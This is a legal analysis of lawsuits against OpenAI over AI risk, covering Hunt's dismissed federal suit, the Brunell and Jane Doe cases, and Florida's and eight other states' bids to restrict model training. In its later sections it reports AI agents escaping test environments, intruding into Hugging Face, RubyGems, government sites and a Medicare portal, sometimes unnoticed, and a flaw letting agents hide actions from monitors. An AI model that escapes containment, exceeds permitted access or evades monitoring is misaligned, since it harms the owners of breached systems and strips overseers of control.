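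Hunt also lost his first chance at an emergency order through a procedural mistake. He had filed a motion for a temporary restraining order and preliminary injunction with his original complaint, but the motion lapsed when he replaced that complaint with an amended one on May 22. The amended complaint included interim orders among its requests, but the federal rules require a separate motion, and he did not file another. The court therefore never applied the *Winter* test to his case.

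### Why the court found no injury

OpenAI challenged the complaint on its face, so the court took Hunt's factual allegations as true and considered whether they would be enough. Neither side had to prove anything about how safe ChatGPT was. The court remarked that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that using AI carries certain risks.

Hunt's own allegations described the threatened harms as only possible. The court quoted his claims that professional jobs in Hawaii "could" face disruption, that tourism faced "potential" disruption, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and it put the uncertain words in italics. *Clapper* requires a threatened injury to be certainly impending, and the court found only "a highly attenuated chain of possibilities".

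The allegation about jobs relies on such a chain. Before OpenAI's systems could harm Hunt in this way, they would have to become good enough to replace professionals, employers in Hawaii would have to adopt them, those employers would have to cut jobs as a result, and Hunt's own work would have to be among the jobs lost. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, even though each step is likely. The court did no such calculation, and *Clapper* does not set a percentage, but judges count the steps because each uncertain step makes the injury less likely.

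More definite wording would probably not have saved the complaint, because the court also called the allegations conclusory, meaning that they asserted a harm without supporting facts. Still, the ruling puts careful plaintiffs in a difficult position, because an honest prediction about future AI contains words like "could" and "may", and the court treated those words as evidence that the injury was speculative.

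The court added that the economic and social harms were too general to be concrete, and that Hunt had not shown how they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. It relied on *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said the injury requirement keeps out "concerned bystanders" whose objections are only legal, moral, ideological or political.

Hunt answered that he was more than a bystander because he had specialised knowledge of AI risk and had worked on the problem for years. The court found no case in which expertise had given a plaintiff standing in federal court, and several that weighed against his argument. In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), the Ninth Circuit called a plaintiff's claimed computer expertise irrelevant. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that an environmental group's long concern and expertise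 did not entitle it to sue as a representative of the public. Expertise doesn't show that a plaintiff is personally at risk, though it may make them a useful witness.

Hunt had a better argument under state law. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he said recognised a particular injury in people with technical expertise and a long involvement in a public issue. The federal court did not dispute his reading, but it held that anyone suing in federal court must meet the stricter federal standard, even when every claim rests on state law.

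That suggests Hunt may have chosen the wrong court. Had he filed in a Hawaii state court, OpenAI could have tried to move the case to federal court, but the federal court would have had to send it back if it lacked jurisdiction. OpenAI would then have had to choose between arguing that Hunt lacked federal standing and keeping the case in federal court.

### One company among several

The court also found that Hunt had not satisfied the redressability requirement. OpenAI pointed out that he had not alleged that it was the only company offering AI systems to the public, or that its competitors had adequate safeguards. The court agreed that he had not explained how removing OpenAI from Hawaii would cure the problems he described while similar companies with comparable systems kept operating. The plaintiffs in the collider case could not get effective relief because CERN was absent, whereas Hunt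 had the company he considered the main culprit in court but not its competitors.

Hunt replied that OpenAI was ignoring its own "overwhelming market position". He relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which he read as allowing relief against a major contributor to a problem even when other contributors remain. In that case, Massachusetts and others challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Supreme Court held that the state had standing, even though nobody could tell how much regulating those emissions would reduce global warming.

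The Hawaii court distinguished the case because Congress had authorised that kind of challenge to the agency. A plaintiff to whom Congress has given a procedural right can assert it "without meeting all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy". Hunt asserted no such right. The Supreme Court had also given weight to Massachusetts's status as a state, whereas Hunt was a private citizen.

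These differences are real, but they don't fully answer Hunt, because the Supreme Court also reasoned that a partial remedy can be worth having. A stronger answer is that chatbot users can switch to another product within minutes, whereas other sources of carbon dioxide don't automatically emit more when American cars emit less. Suppose OpenAI handles 60 of every 100 chatbot requests in Hawaii, and a court bars it from the state. If its users give up chatbots, 60 requests disappear. If they take 55 of those requests to competitors, only 5 disappear, and the order achieves very little despite OpenAI's large market share.

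A plaintiff could respond to this by suing several developers at once, as the nonprofits in California later did, or by challenging something that only one company does. Hunt came close to the second approach when he alleged that OpenAI had removed significant guardrails against misinformation in April 2025. If he had tied a specific injury to that decision, the existence of competitors with better guardrails would have helped him.

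### The political question argument

OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, an objection that a plaintiff would find hard to overcome by adding facts about an injury. Under this doctrine, federal courts leave some disputes to the elected branches, either because the Constitution assigns the matter to them or because judges have no legal standard for deciding it. In its June 17 motion, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI said that the court could not resolve Hunt's complaints "without subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". The company also argued that nuisance law does not reach "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product".

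Hunt answered that the elected branches had not acted. In his article he wrote that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI. He then cited the Senate's removal of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large federal budget law, and argued that this left states free to regulate AI. OpenAI replied on August 12 that the argument "lacks merit", as MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports, and that the doctrine bars claims resting on "policy choices and value determinations".

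The court declined to decide the point because it had already found that it lacked jurisdiction, and because an amended complaint might make the argument irrelevant. OpenAI and other developers can therefore raise the argument again.

The removal of the moratorium helps Hunt a little, because his claims came from state law and Congress had chosen not to displace such law, but it does not imply that a federal judge should regulate AI. The failure of his bills in Hawaii's legislature does not help him much. He sees it as a failure to act, but OpenAI could argue that the legislature considered the idea and preferred not to regulate AI.

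The doctrine fits the case less well than OpenAI suggested. The Hawaii court cited *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), in which relatives of people killed or injured by Israeli army bulldozers sued the manufacturer. The Ninth Circuit refused to hear the case because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, so the court could not have ruled for the families without questioning US foreign policy. The doctrine can therefore protect a private company, but *Corrie* involved a specific government decision, and no comparable decision authorised the release of ChatGPT. Courts also routinely decide whether products are defective, and a product's novelty does not make that a political question.

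OpenAI's argument is strongest against the order Hunt wanted, because someone would have to decide which safety measures were "comprehensive" and when the company had done enough. Hunt tried to avoid this problem by taking the standards from OpenAI's statements. A judge could check whether the company spends 20 per cent of its computing resources on safety research, but would have to invent a definition of "meaningful oversight", another of his demands. The protocols for Hawaii's resources seem to be Hunt's own addition. A company's public statement of its intentions also does not by itself create a duty that a stranger can enforce.

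### The second attempt

The court set October 8, 2025, as the deadline for a second amended complaint and warned Hunt that he might not get another chance if he again failed to show standing. Courts usually read filings by people without lawyers generously, but the court said it would not do so for Hunt because he is a lawyer.

Hunt filed again and asked the court to enjoin the use of AI in Hawaii. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that on October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond. By then, 156 days had passed since the first complaint, longer than many frontier training runs, and no judge had yet considered whether an emergency order was justified. OpenAI repeated its earlier argument that possible future harms are not an injury and that keeping OpenAI alone out of Hawaii would not redress them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says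 Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The legal press does not seem to have reported a later ruling, so it is unclear whether the second amended complaint survived or how the judge ruled on the motion for a restraining order.

### Other plaintiffs against OpenAI

Before *Hunt*, a judge in the Northern District of California had dismissed a similar complaint about AI's risks to humanity in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a decision the Hawaii court quoted with approval. The judge accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Like *Hunt*, the case suggests that a general complaint will fail even if the judge takes the concern seriously. It does not show whether a specific victim who asked for less would do better, but two state cases from 2026 give some idea.

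In the first, *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), a Vermont man asked the Vermont Superior Court to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. Brunell said he had identified four entities in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that a planned update would harm or destroy them. He filed his emergency motions on March 4, 2026, and Judge Daniel Richardson denied them that evening.

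Richardson did not need to decide what the entities were. Brunell's motion assumed that they were autonomous beings with free will, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its software, and that they could and did appoint him to speak for them. Even if all this were true, Brunell was not a lawyer, and a plaintiff generally cannot assert someone else's legal rights. Brunell also claimed a loss of his own income, which depended on access to the platform. Richardson treated this as a contract matter and a question of money, and a loss of money does not count as irreparable harm. But he left the case open and said he would hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction once Brunell had served the papers on OpenAI.

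*Brunell* also gives reason not to expect too much of state courts. Vermont's standing test closely resembles the federal one, and Richardson took the test from a Vermont decision that cites *Lujan*.

The second case had the opposite outcome. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her, and that the chatbot had fed his delusions. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers supported the request with sworn declarations, threatening voicemails and dozens of fake psychological reports about her that the man had allegedly generated with ChatGPT and sent to her family and colleagues. Police arrested him in January 2026, but a court ordered his release on April 8 because the state had delayed his transfer to a mental health facility.

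Doe had unusual evidence of what had happened inside OpenAI, because the man had copied her on his emails with the company. According to her application, OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", rejected his appeal, then reversed itself a day later and apologised. In November she reported him to OpenAI by name. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

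Doe sued on April 9. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that four days later, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also gave the company until April 17 to hand over the man's chat logs to her lawyers. Doe had asked for more, including warnings to other potential victims and to the police, but the article mentions no order on those points.

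### Whether a named victim and a narrow request make the difference

| | *Hunt* | *Brunell* | *Doe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal, Hawaii | State, Vermont | State, California |
| Who faces the harm | Residents of Hawaii | Four alleged AI entities, and Brunell's income | Doe |
| Request | Keep OpenAI's products out of the state | Stop changes to a model | Lock one user's account and hand over his chats |
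| First decision on an emergency order | None in 134 days | Refused the same day | Granted after 4 days |

Doe had a personal injury, asked for little, and won. But her case differs from Hunt's in too many other ways for us to tell whether those two features were decisive. She had a law firm and documents, and she was in a state court with a more flexible test for interim orders. According to her lawyers, California judges weigh the likelihood of success and the harm to each side on a sliding scale, much like the one Justice Ginsburg favoured in *Winter*.

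OpenAI also had little reason to oppose the order. It said it had suspended the account on April 8, although Doe's lawyers say it promised the suspension on April 9, after they had announced the motion. The order mainly prevented OpenAI from restoring the account. That had some value, since OpenAI had allegedly restored it once before, but the case is limited evidence of how a judge would rule if a developer strongly opposed an order.

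A concrete and personal injury would have solved only the first of Hunt's problems. Suppose he had been a translator whose main client had replaced him with ChatGPT. He would have had such an injury, but money can normally make up for lost income, and the client might have switched to another chatbot if OpenAI had left the state.

If Doe had asked the judge to make OpenAI withdraw the model her stalker used, for all users, her injury and evidence would have been the same. But her lawyers had argued that locking one account would cost OpenAI nothing and that she should not have to post a bond, and neither argument would have worked for the larger request. The judge would have had to weigh her safety against the interests of millions of people who had done nothing to her.

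The narrow request also helped with the problem of competitors. Doe's stalker could have opened an account with another company, just as Hunt's neighbours could have used another chatbot. But only OpenAI had his existing chats, and Doe could protect herself better once she knew what he had written. Similar products from other companies therefore didn't matter for that part of the order.

Naming a victim thus mostly helps with standing, and making a narrow request helps with redressability and the balance of hardships. *Brunell* is consistent with this. The plaintiff named himself as the victim and identified a specific change to the software, but his loss was financial, and the order would have prevented OpenAI from updating a product that many others used.

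The features that helped Doe also make her case less useful to someone who wants to stop a training run. The order did not change the model or restrict any other user. A training run has no individual account to lock, and a halt would affect everyone who would have used the finished model. The order to produce the chat logs may be a more useful precedent. It gave an outsider access to internal records eight days after she sued. A plaintiff who could show a similar personal danger might ask for test results in the same way.

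*Brunell* and *Doe* also show that courts can act within hours or days. Slow judges were only part of Hunt's problem, because he had no motion for an emergency order pending for most of the 134 days.

### How often AI cases end this way

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, surveyed AI disputes across the federal courts. They searched a government database for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. They found 727 and discarded 168 as irrelevant, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026. After developing categories by hand on small samples, they used the language model GPT-5 to classify the rest. They then checked a random sample of 50 and found close agreement on the topics (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement after allowing for chance).

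| Main topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal proceedings, such as AI-written filings | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

Without the first row, 342 opinions remain. Individuals were plaintiffs in 150 of them, and corporations were defendants in 265. Only 44 of the 342 concerned generative AI, the kind of system Hunt wanted to keep out of Hawaii, and 25 of those 44 dated from 2025.

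Yu and Hutson conclude that procedural thresholds "often disposed of claims before harms could be litigated". They describe defendants who contest standing or the court's jurisdiction over them, invoke a contract requiring private arbitration, or rely on section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Their conclusion is plausible, and *Hunt* fits it well, but they count topics, parties and technologies and do not report how many cases ended at each threshold.

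Its comparison with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms, is more informative. The largest relevant category, covering AI safety, failures and limitations, contained 261 incidents, about 26 per cent of the total. Yu and Hutson found no clear counterpart among the court opinions. They attribute such gaps partly to negligence law, which typically requires actual harm, so a near miss gives nobody a claim. Some of the gap may also arise because people settled or never sued, and because the study leaves out state courts, where both Brunell and Doe brought their cases.

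The study also found that plaintiffs often look for a claim earlier in the process, in how a company collected its data or described its product. Existing law gives them clearer rights there, and they can sometimes win without explaining to a judge how the model works.

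## Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County, a state trial court. On September 28 it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and approval. This request went much further than Hunt's, which would have kept OpenAI's products out of one state without restricting its training. Florida could also establish standing more easily, because a state attorney general can sue without showing a personal injury. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

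### The complaint

The suit followed a criminal investigation. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* reports that prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, then accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks while promoting ChatGPT to the public, including children.

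Many of the facts Uthmeier alleged concern advertising. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI presented ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm and to manage users' healthcare, and Altman compared one version to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Uthmeier contrasted them with an international study by broadcasters, in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45 per cent of the time. No court has tested these allegations.

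Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The trade-practices and public nuisance claims are the two that matter for training. The trade-practices claim rests on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), and the state wants an order compelling OpenAI to comply with the act, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy organisation. The state also wants the court to classify both Altman and ChatGPT as public nuisances, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported.

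### Why the attorney general needs no injury of his own

Hunt sued on his own behalf in federal court, so he had to show that OpenAI had harmed him or was about to. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier sued on behalf of the public in state court, where Article III does not apply, and he does not need to identify a Floridian whom the next model would harm. The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) authorizes his department to sue once it determines that doing so serves the public interest, and he stated in the complaint that it had made that determination.

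The usual reason for treating a state differently is that it has an interest in people obeying its laws, whether or not a particular victim comes forward. The injury requirement keeps private citizens from bringing every public grievance to a judge. An attorney general has a limited budget and answers to voters, which also keeps some grievances out of court. But voters can reward an attorney general for suing an unpopular company, so the decision to sue is weak evidence that the case is sound.

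Uncertainty about future harm still matters in a state's suit, but at a later stage. Hunt's case ended before anyone examined its substance because his allegations were about what AI "could" do. Florida can make similar predictions and still get a hearing, where the judge will ask whether the state is likely to win. A state can also investigate before it sues, while a private plaintiff normally has to wait for discovery. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for answers about the Hugging Face intrusion.

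### The attempt to move the case to federal court

OpenAI tried to transfer the suit to the federal court for the Southern District of Florida, a step called removal. A defendant can remove a case only if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. Tom's Hardware reports that Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court because the defendants "clearly fail[ed] to satisfy the requirements" for federal jurisdiction.

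The complaint had left OpenAI few grounds for removing the case to federal court. One common ground is that a claim arises under federal law, but Uthmeier relied only on Florida law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. Another is that the parties are citizens of different states, which is how Hunt had reached federal court. But a state is not a citizen of any state for this purpose, so a suit it brings in its own interest does not qualify.

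Removal also delays a case, because the state court cannot act until the federal court returns it. Florida filed its motion 119 days after the complaint. The state could have asked for an interim order on the first day, although most of the incidents it later relied on had not yet happened or become public.

### The motion of September 28

Uthmeier asked for six orders. As WLRN lists them, OpenAI would have to stop:

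1. developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
2. offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
3. collecting and processing data from Florida children under 13 without written notice of how it uses the data;
4. misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn about them;
5. misrepresenting ChatGPT as having human attributes;
6. letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

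Five of these concern how OpenAI sells or runs a product that Floridians already use. They fit a consumer-protection statute well, and a judge could grant them without considering catastrophic risk. Only the order on developing models would affect training.

That order fits the statute less well. FDUTPA prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in "trade or commerce", which it defines by activities such as advertising, offering and providing goods or services. OpenAI could argue that it isn't offering anyone anything when it trains a model it may never release. Florida could reply that training is how OpenAI makes the product it sells, and that the company misleads customers about how safely it does so. But the natural remedy for a misleading statement is to correct it, and telling customers that the training was dangerous would end the deception without reducing the danger.

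Florida therefore also relies on public nuisance, which concerns the danger itself. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), reposting a report from Ars Technica, quotes the state's description of OpenAI as "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". In the same filing, the state wrote that only divine grace had so far kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. The warning is effective, but in making it the state also concedes that neither has happened. Courts can forbid a nuisance before it does any damage, but they have traditionally looked for a high probability of damage.

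In the state's most original argument, Uthmeier described the motion as a rare one that the defendants had already publicly endorsed, saying, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company can consistently support a rule that binds all its competitors and oppose an order that binds only itself, because the order would restrict it alone while the others caught up. Asking a government to legislate also does not amount to consenting to an injunction.

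The order's wording would also need revision. It covers "any" AI model, so on its face OpenAI would need approval to train even a small program that transcribes speech. It leaves open who counts as an independent reviewer, what the reviewers would examine, and whether OpenAI could appeal to the judge if they refused approval. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe the prohibited acts in reasonable detail, so the judge would have to settle at least some of these points.

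### Whether Florida must prove irreparable harm

A private plaintiff in Florida has to show that irreparable harm is likely, much as under *Winter*. According to Tom's Hardware, the state argues that an attorney general enforcing FDUTPA has to show only a "clear legal right" to relief, and that likely success on the merits establishes that right.

Florida case law supports this argument. In *P.M. Realty & Investments v. City of Tampa* (2000), a state appeals court said that judges presume irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, its general power to protect health, safety and welfare. The legislature has already decided that the prohibited conduct is harmful, so the judge does not reconsider that question in each case. Florida's rules also let the judge excuse the state from posting the security that a private plaintiff would have to post.

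If the presumption applies, the judge might not reach the step of the *Winter* test that a small chance of an immense loss, as in the collider example, would fail.

But the presumption applies only if the defendant is probably breaking the law, and Florida's request to stop training is weakest on this point. No Florida statute requires developers to get approval before training a model. The state has to show that training without approval is itself an unfair practice or a nuisance, which will probably require proving much of the danger that the presumption would have let it assume. FDUTPA also excludes claims for personal injury or death. Florida can answer that it is enforcing the law, not seeking damages for injuries, but OpenAI could argue that the legislature did not intend a consumer statute to deal with lethal risks. The presumption is therefore reliable for the orders about advertising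 and children, but doubtful for the order about training.

### A pause that ended before the hearing

On the Friday before Florida filed its motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models after one of its agents found a gap in a training environment and reached a public chatbot. This was the company's second pause of the summer. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that first pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

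| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida sues |
| August 18 | OpenAI's first pause becomes public |
| September 20 | Second pause begins |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces the second pause |
| September 28 | Florida asks for a temporary injunction |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |
| October 14 | Eight other states sue |
| October 23 | OpenAI discloses that it has resumed |

When Florida filed, OpenAI could have argued that a court order would add little, because it had already halted the work voluntarily and Pusateri said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". It could also have argued that an order might hinder engineers who understood the problem better than any judge.

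Even then, the state had a good answer, because OpenAI alone would decide when it was confident enough and Florida wanted someone else to make that decision. Under the federal rule on voluntary cessation, courts are suspicious of a defendant's promise for the same reason. Florida's courts have their own law on mootness, but a judge would probably find the reasoning persuasive. The pause would not have made the whole case moot anyway, because it did not affect advertising or children's data.

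But a court that keeps a case alive may still refuse an injunction. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government sued over a man who sat on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned from the boards in question. The Supreme Court held that his resignation did not make the case moot, but it upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction because the government had not shown enough danger that the violation would recur. OpenAI could have similarly argued that, even if the case was not moot, an order was unnecessary while the company was being careful.

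Events then weakened that argument. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" of its frontier models on October 1, three days after the motion. (Reinforcement learning trains a model further by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI disclosed this publicly on October 23, so for 22 days anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. A judge who had declined to act in early October because of the pause would have relied on outdated information, unless OpenAI's lawyers had told the court that training had resumed.

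Resuming training does not show that the pause was insincere. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving the company's models to offline environments and using its strongest models to look for ways out. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training. The company reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than finding no route at all.

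Outside evaluators' findings also give the state some help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Florida could argue that this supports requiring independent approval. OpenAI could respond that it invited the reviewers without being ordered to, and that the review worked.

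OpenAI paused its training twice in one summer, which shows that it can stop within days and undercuts any claim that it could not comply with an order to do so. A voluntary pause can also end well before a court rules. The second pause lasted 11 days, and the judge had still not decided the motion about seven weeks after it was filed. If OpenAI pauses again before a ruling, it will have a harder time arguing that an order is unnecessary, because it resumed training after both earlier pauses.

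### OpenAI's own warnings as evidence

Florida has little direct evidence of what happens inside OpenAI's training runs, so it relies heavily on what the company and its people have published. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote, "I believe broader interventions are required." Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw "a meaningful risk" that accelerating capabilities would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Tom's Hardware reports that he also said OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

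Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Florida's evidence code makes an exception when an opponent uses a party's own statements against it, since a party does not need to cross-examine itself. The exception also covers statements by a company's employees and agents, but only those about matters within their role and made while they held that role.

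| Evidence | Speaker's link to OpenAI | Usable as OpenAI's own statement? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's UN remarks | Chief executive, and a defendant himself | Almost certainly | The standard he thinks training should meet |
| Pachocki's essay | Chief scientist | Probably | The need for outside intervention |
| Christiano's warning | New board member | Arguable | The general risk, and OpenAI's progress in reducing it |
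| Letter from 1,300 AI industry employees | Mixed | Mostly not | Opinion in the industry |
| Resignation post by Jacob Coxon | Former researcher, at Anthropic when he resigned | No | A former insider's opinion |
| OpenAI's incident reports | The company | Almost certainly | Specific failures of containment |

Christiano's statement is the hardest in the table to attribute to the company. A single director does not usually speak for a company, and someone announcing that he has joined a board may be giving an opinion he already held. Florida could avoid the problem by calling him or Coxon to testify about what they had seen.

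Admitting a statement only allows the judge to consider it. OpenAI could still explain or contradict it, and would probably point out that all three of its people were talking about AI development in general. Christiano's warning concerns a rapid acceleration of capabilities. To connect that warning to a particular run at OpenAI, a judge would also need to find that the run would contribute to the acceleration, that the resulting model could escape control, that the company's current safeguards would fail, and that this would harm Floridians. Most of the facts needed for these findings are in technical records that Florida does not yet have.

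Altman's remark is more useful to the state because it contains a test. Florida can ask OpenAI to produce the "extremely strong case" for its current run. In Hunt's suit, a company's statement of its intentions did not create a duty that a stranger could enforce. Under a consumer-protection statute, however, if a company tells the public that it trains only under certain conditions and then ignores them, an attorney general can call the statement deceptive. OpenAI would answer that Altman was telling an audience of diplomats what companies ought to do, not making a promise to customers in Florida.

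The incident reports avoid the problem of generality. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the events that Florida cited: the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempts to break into US government websites, and access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI would struggle to deny that its agents did these things, because its own reports describe them. The incidents make it much more plausible that a future run will produce another unauthorised intrusion.

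The incidents do not establish a danger to civilisation, and none of the named targets is a Florida institution. OpenAI can say that it has repaired the weaknesses behind them. Florida would then have to argue from the pattern that each round of repairs came after one incident and was followed by another. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, notes that some of the intrusions took place without OpenAI's knowledge. That may be the most damaging fact for the company, since its case against outside approval depends on its ability to supervise its own models.

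### Training outside Florida

All five OpenAI entities in the suit have their principal place of business in San Francisco, and OpenAI can train a model in any state or country where it has data centres. An injunction under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) is "effective throughout the state". Based on this wording, Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would have force outside Florida.

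Florida can read the phrase differently. A circuit court covers only part of the state, so the phrase may just make clear that the court's order also binds people in the rest of Florida. Judges have long ordered people under their authority to do things elsewhere, such as signing over land in another state. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could fine it, and its Florida revenue would help the state collect.

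A court can hear claims against an out-of-state company when they are connected with what the company does in the state. To show that connection, the Florida Attorney General relied on ChatGPT's millions of Florida users, tens of thousands of them under 13. This is a good basis for the claims about advertising and children, but a weaker one for controlling the training of an unreleased model in another state. The training may also be connected to Florida through user data. The complaint alleges that OpenAI uses conversations to improve ChatGPT unless the user changes the default setting, so Floridians' conversations may be used in the training. An order based on that connection would naturally stop OpenAI from using those conversations but allow the rest of the training run to continue.

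The US Constitution also limits how far one state may control commerce in the others. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pigs lived in other states, so the law pushed farmers there to rebuild their barns. The Supreme Court let the law stand and refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects outside the state. But California's law covered only pork sold in California. Florida's proposed order is closer to regulating how companies in other states make their products, whether or not they sell them in Florida.

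A judge could bring the order nearer to the California law by barring OpenAI from offering a new model in Florida unless an independent body had approved how the company trained it. OpenAI could still train the model as it liked by not offering it there. Whether the order would change the training depends on how much business OpenAI would lose. To take invented figures, suppose a new model would earn 100 units of revenue in its first year, 4 of them in Florida, and that getting approval would delay its release everywhere and cost 25. OpenAI would do better to give up Florida. If eight other states of the same size obtained the same order, staying out of all nine would cost 36, and OpenAI would do better to seek approval. One state's order might therefore have little effect on training unless other states obtained similar orders.

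A restriction on sales would be the easiest version of the order to defend under the Constitution, but it would not cover models before their release, when most of Florida's incidents seem to have occurred. The Hugging Face intrusion came from models that were still being tested and not yet available to the public. OpenAI notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

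### The eight suits of October

On October 14 eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the common allegation that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people. The suits also seek to bar self-improving models unless they are aligned with human values.

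| | Florida's motion | The eight suits |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | One | Eight |
| Models covered | Any new model | Self-improving models |
| Condition | Independent guardrails and approval | Alignment with human values |
| What a judge would check | Whether an independent body approved | What the model is disposed to do |

Separate suits give the states eight chances to persuade a judge. OpenAI cannot easily combine them in one court, because the federal procedure for combining similar cases does not cover suits in state courts. Cannon's ruling does not bind federal judges elsewhere, but if these suits also rest only on state law, OpenAI would face the same obstacles in trying to move them to federal court. The judges could also define alignment differently, and OpenAI would then have to train one model that satisfied the strictest definition.

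Florida's condition is easier to apply because a judge can find out whether an approval exists without understanding the model. The condition in the eight suits depends on the model itself, and both of its main terms are unclear. This is a problem because a company that faces punishment for disobeying an order is entitled to know what the order prohibits. "Self-improving" might mean a model that changes its own weights with no human involved. It might also mean a model that writes some of the code for its successor, which would cover much of the ordinary work at an AI company. "Human values" is even harder to apply because people disagree about euthanasia, religion and free speech, and a model cannot match everyone's views.

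A judge could make the condition more definite by using OpenAI's Model Specifications, the published rules for how its models should behave. The judge would not have to choose the values, but OpenAI would write the standard and could change it. A better starting point might be a short list of things that nearly everyone agrees a model must not do, such as entering other people's computers without permission or evading the developer's monitoring. Several of the 2026 incidents would clearly have violated such a list. A court could enforce it, though it would not cover everything people mean by alignment.

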